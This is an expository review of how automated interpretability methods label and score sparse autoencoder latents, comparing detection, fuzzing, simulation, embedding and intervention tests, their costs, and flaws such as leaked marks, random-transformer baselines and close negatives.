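Two tests can leave the same share of latents unlabeled but reject the labels of different latents. Suppose each test fails the lower-scoring half of the labels, and the scores are roughly normally distributed. The rank correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation scores then implies that about 35 percent of the labels that fail detection would pass simulation. Fuzzing and simulation scores have a correlation of 0.75, which implies that about 22 percent of the labels that fail fuzzing would pass simulation.

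The researchers also compared the tests with human judgment. People rated how well a label fit a text on a four-point scale, from being unrelated to the text to describing its token activations. They rated 700 texts for 81 labels. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

With 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be chance, but the gap between those three and the other two is too large to be chance. The ratings may also share a weakness with the tests. The wording of the scale suggests that people saw only activating texts. If so, they couldn't have noticed when a label also fit many texts that don't activate the latent. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such ratings measure only recall, and in their experiments recall never fell when a description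 became too broad.

The tests also differ greatly in cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs for scoring 100,000 latents with 100 excerpts each, at the prices of the time.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

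Embedding costs only about $50. The cheaper form of simulation gets the predictions for a whole excerpt from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so the $31,500 figure for Claude is mostly theoretical, and simulating with those models would mean paying for the token-by-token form.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible. They suggest fuzzing and detection for judging labels, and embedding for a first rough sort. Detection was also the most stable test in the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues. When two tests are used, the share of latents left unlabeled depends on whether a label must pass both or only one. With the estimated failure rates for a pass mark of 0.70, at most 33 percent of latents are unlabeled if passing one test is enough, since a label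 then has to fail both to be rejected. At least 41 percent are unlabeled if a label must pass both.

### Labels that pass one test and fail another

One latent in layer 8 of the Gemma autoencoder has the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal or descriptive. This label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

The latent is active on the verbs in phrases such as "This is needed because Magento" and "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, these verbs are marked, so the scorer only has to recognize that "is" is a linking verb and that most randomly marked tokens aren't. Detection has no marks, and a large share of English excerpts contain a linking verb, so the label does little to help the scorer identify the excerpts that activate the latent. The scorer rejected both phrases above and accepted a sentence about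 preventing larger problems and another about a neuroscientist's view of some research.

Detection scoring revealed a real fault in the label, which identifies the kind of token but not the contexts in which the latent is active. The score of 0.43 is slightly worse than guessing. With 200 excerpts, that shortfall could be chance, or the note about a formal tone may have led the scorer to choose the wrong excerpts.

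Another latent in the same layer has a label about URLs that contain query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the marked text is either part of a link or ordinary words, and the label makes it easy to tell the two apart. In simulation, the scorer has to predict which parts of the link are active, and the label contains no information about that.

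A hypothetical case shows how much this can lower a correlation. Suppose the latent is active on one token in each of 100 activating excerpts, always with the same strength. Each excerpt has 32 tokens, and the URL takes up 20 of them. The scorer predicts equal activity on the entire URL and none in 100 non-activating excerpts. The active tokens are a share $k = 100/6{,}400$ of the total, and the predicted ones are a share $m = 2{,}000/6{,}400$. Because every active token is among the predicted ones, the correlation is

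$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k(1-m)}{m(1-k)}} \approx 0.19$$

I chose these numbers to match the published score, but a scorer can find every URL, flag nothing in other text and still get 0.19. For someone who wants to know roughly what the latent responds to, the label is much better than that score suggests.

A label can score higher on simulation than on embedding, or lower. One label, which describes logical operators and conjunctions, including words that add information, scored 0.73 on simulation. The scorer correctly predicted activity on "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit and its installation. Other activating excerpts were about potato bread and a comic-book interview. The label scored only 0.43 on embedding because the excerpts share no topic and their meaning isn't close to a description of conjunctions.

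The opposite happened with a label about words that connect clauses or indicate movement and progression. Its embedding score was 0.74, since most activating excerpts mention motion, but its simulation score was only 0.04 because the label is too vague to identify which tokens activate the latent. In one passage, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" in "to speak", but missed the phrase "to close down", where the latent was active.

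### Stronger scorers

A label can also fail because the scorer doesn't apply it well. Paulo and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the scorer. The table gives medians, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in parentheses.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B as scorer | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
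| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

The 8B fuzzing and detection figures also appear in the comparison of explainers, so the contrast between Claude and the 70B model is more reliable. These two have the same median on fuzzing and similar medians on detection, but Claude is better at simulation. That makes sense because judging whether a marked word fits a label is fairly easy, while predicting an activation strength for every token leaves a stronger model more room to improve.

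Claude and the 70B model give similar median detection scores, but Claude's scores are more spread out, so which scorer fails more labels depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.70, about 46 percent of labels fail with Claude and 41 percent with the 70B model. At 0.85, about 72 percent fail with Claude and 75 percent with the 70B model. One possible reason for the wider spread is that Claude applies labels more strictly, which would lower the scores of vague labels and raise those of precise ones.

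The tests also agree slightly more when the scorer is stronger. On a sample of 100 latents, using Claude instead of the 70B model for simulation raised the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement between tests therefore comes from scoring mistakes, but most of it remains with Claude.

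EleutherAI found that scores from large and small scorers correlate, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's scores into the other's. That might correct the overall share of failures, but not the result for a label that only the stronger scorer can apply correctly. The labels that human experts wrote for Parkhamchuk and Payne may be like this, since the qualifications in them seem to have caused a small scorer to make errors.

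### Random text and close negatives

The difficulty of detection also depends on which non-activating excerpts it includes. If a label matches every activating excerpt and a share $f$ of the non-activating ones, a perfect scorer gives it a balanced accuracy of $1 - f/2$. For the label "the word stop", $f$ is close to zero on random text, so the score is close to 1. The score falls to 0.75 if half of the non-activating excerpts contain "stop", and to 0.5, the same as guessing, if they all do.

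Researchers can find such close negatives automatically in two ways. One is EleutherAI's idea of using latents with similar decoder directions. The other is an option in Delphi, described in its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, that searches for non-activating excerpts whose embeddings are similar to those of activating ones. This finds texts with similar meanings, but not necessarily the same words. For the "stop" latent, it might return passages about quitting or refusing. It would also make embedding scoring much harder, because an embedding model has trouble telling the selected excerpts from activating ones.

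*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares random excerpts with close negatives of the first type. Each latent was tested on up to 50 excerpts that activated it, 50 random excerpts that did not, and up to 50 that did not but activated a latent with a similar decoder direction. Requiring the tested latent to be inactive avoids the false counterexamples in EleutherAI's earlier attempt. The scorer answered yes or no for each excerpt, and the AUC was calculated from its relative confidence in the two answers.

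For each model, the table gives the mean AUC over about 100 randomly chosen latents from a standard autoencoder. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B scored each other's labels.

| Model | Qwen explains, random | Qwen explains, close | Mistral explains, random | Mistral explains, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
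| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Every score is lower on close negatives, by an average of 0.12 with Qwen's labels and 0.08 with Mistral's. The labels still do better than chance, so they contain some information that distinguishes a latent from its neighbors. But much of their success on random text comes from excerpts that are easy to reject.

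Some differences seen on random text also disappear on close negatives. On random text, Qwen's labels scored by Mistral do better than Mistral's labels scored by Qwen, but the two pairings are level on close negatives. Labels for Gemma 2 9B score 0.06 to 0.08 higher than those for GPT-2 on random text, but the two models are practically tied on close negatives. The Gemma autoencoder has 14,336 latents and the GPT-2 one has 3,072, so Gemma's latents may have closer neighbors, which would make its test harder.

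These averages don't include a pass mark, but a drop of this size could considerably change the unlabeled share. If close negatives lowered every detection score for the 70B Llama's labels by 0.10, the share below 0.70 would rise from 41 percent to about 64 percent. This is only an illustration, because AUC and accuracy are different scales and the drop would vary between latents.

Some of those extra failures would come from the autoencoder rather than the labeler. An autoencoder can split one concept between two latents, such as two that both respond to "stop" in ways that no short description can separate. Text that activates one then fits any reasonable label for the other. Such a label would pass against random text but fail against close negatives, even with a better explainer.

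## How bad labels earn good scores

A bad label can pass a test if the way the test marks or cuts its excerpts shows the scorer which ones activate the latent, because the scorer then doesn't need the label. It can also pass if the test includes few of the texts on which it would fail, as many tests do. Either problem can make the share of latents left unlabeled look too small.

### Answers hidden in the marks

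Chen found the first problem in fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for a GPT-2 autoencoder. Each test has 20 activating excerpts and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia cuts the activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In a random sample of 500 latents, that activation fell on the middle token in 91 percent of activating excerpts, so the middle token almost always carries a mark. In the non-activating excerpts, the software picks the marked positions with a random number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places, and almost never in the middle.

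A scorer that ignored the label and the text, and answered 1 whenever the middle token was marked, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs. The language models that did the scoring, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838 on the same excerpts.

The number of marks also reveals whether an excerpt is activating. In an activating excerpt, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the excerpt's highest activation. To decide how many tokens to mark in a non-activating excerpt, it counts all active tokens, however weak. As a result, non-activating excerpts average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

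Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version produced them. A wrong guess about the seed would change where the marks fall in non-activating excerpts. If those positions are random, the middle-token rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically clear. The counting rule's score of 0.969 doesn't depend on the seed, so it is the safer figure.

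Some other pipelines have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's newer tests for a Gemma autoencoder use longer excerpts in which the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this comparison comes from only 27 runs on 12 latents. Current versions of Delphi always mark the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating excerpt, and a rule that checks for this mark scores 0.978. SAEBench shows its excerpts without marks, so rules that rely on marks cannot work there.

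Delphi has another flaw that could help bad labels. It uses the same seed to draw the explainer's excerpts and the test excerpts. In Chen's build, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts for every latent. A label that fits only the excerpts the explainer saw gets those 10 right.

Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

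The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the marks differ between activating and non-activating excerpts. A condition on the marks, such as "the middle token has one", may hold more often in one kind of excerpt than in the other. TV is the largest such difference in frequency over all possible conditions. If the middle token has a mark in 98 percent of activating excerpts and 2 percent of non-activating ones, TV is at least 0.96, and the middle-token rule scores 0.98.

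If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of excerpt, the total variation distance is zero and every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5. A pipeline could do this by giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of a random activating excerpt of the same length for the same latent. The scorer would then have to use the text to do better than chance. Chen derived this fix but did not build or test it.

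### Whether scorers take the shortcut

These cues raise scores only if the scorer uses them, and it wouldn't have to use them often. Suppose a label is useless, and the scorer applies the middle-token rule to 42 percent of excerpts and guesses on the rest. Its average score is

$$0.42 \times 0.979 + 0.58 \times 0.5 \approx 0.70$$

At a pass mark of 0.70, roughly half of all useless labels would pass.

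The language models don't seem to have relied on whether the middle token was marked. In the tests for 50 latents, 11 activating excerpts had no mark in the middle, and each of three scorers still accepted 9 or 10 of them. All three rejected the five non-activating excerpts that did have a mark there. Sixteen excerpts are too few to be sure, but the experiments of Paulo and colleagues give another reason to doubt that scorers relied on the marks. Random labels got near-chance fuzzing scores in those experiments, and a scorer that relied on marks would have done better if their software had the same flaw.

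It is less clear whether scorers use the number of marks. Scorers tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They might be using the count, or latents with a few sharp activations might be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

Centering the excerpts also affects simulation. On the stored excerpts, predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. Chen therefore preregistered a test of whether centering changes which latents score best. The test used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, to score 49 latents on the stored excerpts and on 64-token windows of ordinary web text. Chen cut these windows so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window.

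The test did not show that centering reorders the latents. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, while its scores on the stored excerpts had a correlation of 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. With one scorer and 49 latents, though, the test could have missed a partial reordering.

The share of latents left unlabeled depends more on how high the scores are than on how they rank the latents. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on the web text, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower, so a fixed pass mark would probably leave more latents unlabeled on the web text. Centering may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also differ in length and in their mix of activating and random text. Length alone probably doesn't explain it either, because Jev still scored 0.476 on longer passages made by joining stored excerpts.

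On the web text, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among latents, so Jev was clearly using the labels. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the latents, and a test without the position cue can measure it. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best rule that doesn't use labels next to every label score.

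Simulation scores can also be high for a scorer that identifies the right excerpts but not the right tokens. OpenAI's published test data for GPT-2 neurons lists the five most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting equal activity on every token of those five, and none elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, but the comparison shows that a scorer can exceed GPT-4's average without distinguishing between tokens within an excerpt.

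### Good scores from a random transformer

Even when a label is accurate, its score doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for the trained models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

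A random network can have describable latents because it still receives the same input vector each time a given token appears. Some information about the token survives the random layers, and an autoencoder can learn to isolate it. In the randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "vegetables" and another to the ampersand. Their labels correctly identified these tokens and scored 0.960 and 1.000.

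As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, which removed the connection between a token and its vector. Label scores then fell to about chance.

The labels for "vegetables" and the ampersand should pass, and a low unlabeled share is correct for latents like these. However, a low share doesn't show that an autoencoder has found concepts the language model computes with. Heap and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show the opposite either. Autoencoders for trained models may well find such concepts, but average label scores can't confirm it.

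Their own data contain a sign that trained models do differ from randomized ones. They measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grows in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents become more abstract, but not in randomized models. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model are active on many different tokens and still have labels that score well. In its randomized versions, labels tend to score worse the more tokens a latent responds to.

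Some labels for the randomized models scored well even though they don't fit the excerpts printed with them.

| What the printed excerpts share | Label, in short | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| "cou", as in "couple" and "Découvrir" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.946 |
| The name Ethel | Organizations or places where people gather | 0.937 |
| "times", as in "story times" | The tokens "rise" and "lock" | 0.910 |

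Heap and colleagues don't discuss these cases. The labels might describe other texts that activate the latents, or the scorer might have had some other way to find the answers. Because the tests used Delphi's code, the scorer could have relied on the marks. It presumably didn't, since the control went through the same tests and scored near 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, pairing the trained language model with an autoencoder that had random weights. Its labels had a median score of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than random labels. The trained autoencoder had a median fuzzing score of 0.76. Three quarters of the random autoencoder's labels scored 0.60 or less on fuzzing, so a pass mark of 0.70 would leave at least three quarters of its latents unlabeled, and probably almost all of them.

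The two experiments are compatible. A latent with random weights responds to an arbitrary mixture of things, so no short label fits it. Heap and colleagues' autoencoders had learned to isolate tokens, and a latent that responds to the word "vegetables" is easy to label whether or not the language model does anything useful with it. Label scores therefore measure whether latents have simple patterns, but not where those patterns come from.

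Label scores can also be similar for very different autoencoders. Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder on Pythia 1B that could use only four latents per token instead of 32. It was clearly worse at reconstructing the model's activations, but its labels scored about as well.

### Matching text that doesn't activate the latent

Clarity and generative accuracy test a label on new text written to fit it. If that text doesn't activate the latent, the label may be bad, or the latent may respond to only some of the texts it seems to represent.

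In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these explanations by leaving out the label. They give GPT-4.1 mini fifteen excerpts that activate a latent and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. If the excerpts all mention watermelon, for example, a new text might be about a watermelon-eating contest. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

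In early trials, when Tian and colleagues also put an automatic label in the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general or imprecise.

The method was applied to an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that text matching the label failed to activate them in at least half of attempts. For 23 of those 82, sensitivity was 0.2 or less.

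A blinded check with human judges suggests that flaws in the generated texts don't explain why they failed to activate the latents. The judges compared single texts with a latent's activating excerpts. They rated 79 percent of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83 percent of real activating texts, and called only one failed text unrelated.

Suppose a latent is labeled "watermelon" and has a sensitivity of 0.2, meaning it activates on only one in five new texts about watermelon. The label still passes detection easily, because every activating excerpt mentions watermelon and almost no random text does. But someone who used the latent to find mentions of watermelon would miss most of them.

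Some texts fit a latent's label but don't activate the latent. If people can't tell these texts from the ones that do activate it, a better label probably can't fix the problem, and the autoencoder would be responsible. One known cause is absorption, where a latent for mathematics, for example, may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead. The labeler could still correct some of these cases, since "mathematics other than algebra" would be a more accurate label for that latent.

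The effect on the unlabeled share is modest in this sample. With a pass mark of 0.9, 714 of the 2,061 tested latents (35 percent) are unlabeled. Also requiring a sensitivity above 0.5 adds another 82 and raises the share to 39 percent. Kim and colleagues also found weak latents that automatic scores had passed. But latents with high sensitivity and low label scores mostly looked interpretable on inspection, so some of the 714 probably failed because of noise in the label test.

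The problem could be larger among the latents that Tian and colleagues excluded. They left out 79 percent of the sampled latents, which were either rarely active or often stopped responding when their excerpts were cut to about 21 tokens. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. If that trend holds, detection scores will miss more of these failures as autoencoders grow.

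### Which mistakes a score can detect

Testing a label on new text written to match it catches labels that are too broad but misses labels that are too narrow. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit responds to the pets in a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision because every picture that fits it activates the unit, even though the label misses the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall, even though half of the pictures that fit it don't activate the unit. A test that measures only precision or only recall would pass one of these bad labels.

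Oikarinen and colleagues measured this weakness in 18 scores with sanity checks that remove inputs from a fitting concept or add random ones. The table shows how often selected scores fell, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Score | Used in | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Human ratings of activating text | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 99% | 54% |
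| AUC | Embedding and surprisal | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | Simulation | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | Some tests that generate inputs | 46% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | Some tests that generate inputs | 60% | 99% |
| F1 | Rarely used for latents | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | Rarely used for latents | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 scores reliably fell after both changes: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and two others that also suit rare concepts. Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. When a unit was active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every score except recall fell if the concept was too broad, but most latents are active far less often.

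Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the check with broader categories, such as all animals instead of dogs, in place of the random additions. Real labels that are too broad usually cover related things in this way.

The researchers also tested whether each score could pick out the correct concepts for units with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0, ordinary correlation reached 0.88. Correlation computed on half top and half random inputs reached only 0.66, so choosing excerpts to save compute can undo much of the benefit of a good formula.

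Detection and tests based on new text tend to miss opposite mistakes, so requiring a label to pass both should catch more bad labels than either test alone. The unlabeled share would then rise or stay the same. Some bad labels would still pass, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat their checks as a minimum requirement for a score. For instance, the checks can't detect a leak in the marks, because they change which inputs a concept covers but not how a pipeline presents its excerpts.

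## Labels and scores based on a latent's effect on output

All the tests so far compare a label with the text that activates its latent. A latent can fail these tests and still have an obvious effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score is 0.6, so it would count as unlabeled at a pass mark of 0.70.

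The latent tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but the active tokens themselves can be almost anything. To label the latent from its activating excerpts, an explainer would have to notice that "the scandal damaged the company's" and "she soon became known for her" lead to similar words, and the scorer would have to make the same kind of prediction for every new excerpt. It is much easier for an explainer to write "promotes words about reputation" when it is shown the latent's effect on output.

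Latents like this one are output-side latents, which made up 7 of the 50 that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked.

### Good activation scores without an effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

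These labels were mediocre even at predicting activations, with an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The labels were worse at predicting the neurons' effects on the model's output. For a label about years, a suitable prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The researchers record the neuron's value on another prompt of the same form, perhaps with "college" in place of the year, then rerun the first prompt with that value inserted. If the neuron carries the concept of a year, the model should now behave as it does on the second prompt. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

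A single neuron may be too small a part of the model for this test, and latents might do better on it. If many neurons share a concept, changing one leaves the others in place, so the output stays the same. Still, if a label had to predict both activations and effects on output, few of these neurons would count as labeled, even though their simulation scores were among the highest in the model.

### Intervention scoring

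Paulo and colleagues developed a test for labels that describe effects. It works as follows.

1. They sample 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the latent, with equal numbers from five bands of activation strength. Ten go to the explainer and 30 are for scoring.
2. They cut off each passage after the first token on which the latent is active.
3. They amplify the latent on that token and on every token the model generates afterwards.
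4. For the explainer's ten prompts, they list the tokens that the amplification promotes most. The explainer summarizes them in a short label. In one example from its instructions, the tokens include "4", "10" and "one", and the label is "numbers".
5. For each of the other 30 prompts, the model generates up to eight tokens with the amplification and up to eight without it.
6. The scorer reads each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and calculates how probable the label is as the next words.

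The score is the average increase in the label's log probability:

$$S(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim G_I(x)}\bigl[\log p(\ell \mid y')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G(x)}\bigl[\log p(\ell \mid y)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a shortened prompt, $G(x)$ is the distribution of the model's normal continuations, $G_I(x)$ is the distribution with the latent amplified, and $p$ is the probability the scorer assigns to the label given the text. If the label "reputation" is four times as probable after the amplified text as after the normal text on every prompt, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A label unrelated to the effect should score about zero.

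The score also depends on how strongly the researchers amplify the latent. The same increase in activation might barely affect the output for one latent and overwhelm it for another. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by how much the model's next-token prediction changes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_{w} q(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{q(w \mid x)}{q_I(w \mid x)}\Bigr]$$

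The sum covers every possible next token $w$, and $q$ and $q_I$ are the model's probabilities without and with the amplification. Suppose words about reputation have a combined probability of 1 percent, and amplification raises it to 42 percent while reducing all other probabilities in proportion. The strength is then

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.42} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.58} \approx 0.49$$

For each latent, a search adjusts the amplification until the divergence is within about 10 percent of a chosen target. Scores at the same target are comparable because every latent changes the model's predictions by about the same amount.

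### Low fuzzing scores and describable effects

Two baselines help interpret the scores. The first applies the same procedure to the latents of a random autoencoder of the same size. The second keeps the trained autoencoder but shuffles the labels among its latents. Trained latents with their own labels scored higher than both baselines, and their lead over random latents was larger with stronger amplification. Shuffling is a useful control because a label that is vague, or that fits any slightly odd text, would still score well when assigned to another latent.

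Paulo and colleagues compared two labels for each latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. One described the text that activates the latent and had a fuzzing score, and the other described the latent's effect on the model's output and had an intervention score. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

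This supports the claim that some latents with poor input labels can have good output labels, but it doesn't show that most of them can, because many latents could still score badly on both tests when the tendency across a layer is weak.

Paulo and colleagues write that "many" latents that would normally go without an interpretation have interpretable effects, but they don't count these latents. Counting them would require a minimum intervention score, which they don't set. One option would be the score that only 5 percent of shuffled labels reach.

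The result may also hold only in some layers. Intervention scores were low in early layers, where they correlated only weakly with fuzzing scores. The two scores also correlated weakly in layer 41, the last one, for reasons that remain unclear.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer and its base version as the scorer. A stronger explainer would probably find describable effects for more latents, so the results may understate how many otherwise unlabeled latents could be labeled by their effect on output. The experiments also excluded latents that were active on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens, so the results don't cover the rarest ones.

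### Can a strong intervention make any latent describable?

When a latent is amplified enough, its direction outweighs everything else in the model's activations. The output then hardly depends on the prompt, and the same few words appear every time, so almost any latent would look easy to describe.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it at low or medium strength had no visible effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "school" would probably get an excellent intervention score at that strength, but the latent is much better described by its input.

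The best answer to this objection is the random autoencoder, whose latents changed the model's predictions by the same amount but had effects that remained hard to describe, even in late layers. Amplification alone was therefore not enough to produce a describable effect at the strengths Paulo and colleagues tested.

Arad and colleagues also tested whether latents produce the tokens they seem to promote. They took the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most, amplified the latent strongly after the prompt "In my experience,", and measured how much the most likely of these tokens gained in probability. On their scale, which runs up to about 1, roughly 60 percent of latents scored below 0.01, so even strong amplification doesn't make most latents produce these tokens. High scores were mostly in later layers. Latents in early layers tended to match their input tokens instead,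 and those in the middle layers scored low on both measures. A latent with a low score can still have a describable effect. For example, the "primary" latent scored almost zero because it produced "school" rather than its own tokens.

Even with the KL divergence fixed at a target value, a label may describe an effect the latent never has in ordinary use. A latent that normally has little influence on the next token is amplified until the divergence reaches that target, perhaps far beyond any activation the latent has on real text.

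Removing a latent avoids this problem, because the change is no larger than the latent's normal contribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used this method on latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose weights point to a coherent group of tokens. It compared each one with a latent of similar strength that was active at the same position but had no such group. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the first latent changed the model's score for that latent's top associated token more than removing the second did. These latents therefore affect the model's output on the text that activates them most strongly.

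On average, 24 percent of latents per layer in the 2B Gemma model and 26 percent in the 9B model had a coherent group of promoted tokens. Liu and Deng set their cutoffs at the medians for one layer, so these shares depend heavily on that choice. The remaining latents may have effects that a list of tokens can't capture, such as changing what later layers attend to or, for some dense latents, how uncertain the model's prediction is.

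### Labels from promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to label a latent's effect on output with less compute. Vocabulary projection multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Without running the model on any text, this estimates which tokens the latent promotes and suppresses. Token change holds the latent at a high value on 32 short passages and records which token scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

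These labels can add to what the activating text shows. One latent in Gemma 2 2B is most active on words such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral", but it promotes "week", "day" and "year". A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes the latent as responding to events and promoting words for when they happen, as in "election year" and "inauguration day".

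Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each label two pass-or-fail tests. The input test uses newly written sentences and is the same kind that He and colleagues used. In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts with the latent held at four values, two positive and two negative. A judge model compares the resulting texts with two other sets, made by changing two random latents, and picks which of the three sets best fits the label, so a useless label would pass a third of the time.

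The chosen values produced KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. A test with divergences of 0.5 and 1 on 800 latents gave similar results but more degenerate text.

The table shows the percentage of latents whose label fails each test, for autoencoders trained on the activation vectors that every layer updates.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, input | Gemma 2 2B, output | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
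|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 43 | 51 | 70 | 28 | 56 | 56 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50 | 44 | 82 | 36 | 76 | 57 |
| Token change | 55 | 45 | 79 | 28 | 75 | 57 |
| All three, in one label | 33 | 35 | 64 | 29 | 40 | 53 |
| All three labels joined | 42 | 33 | 72 | 25 | 58 | 53 |

For Gemma, labels based on the tokens a latent promotes describe its effect on output better than labels based on the text that activates it. For Llama and GPT-2, they are no better, and for Llama, labels from vocabulary projection are clearly worse.

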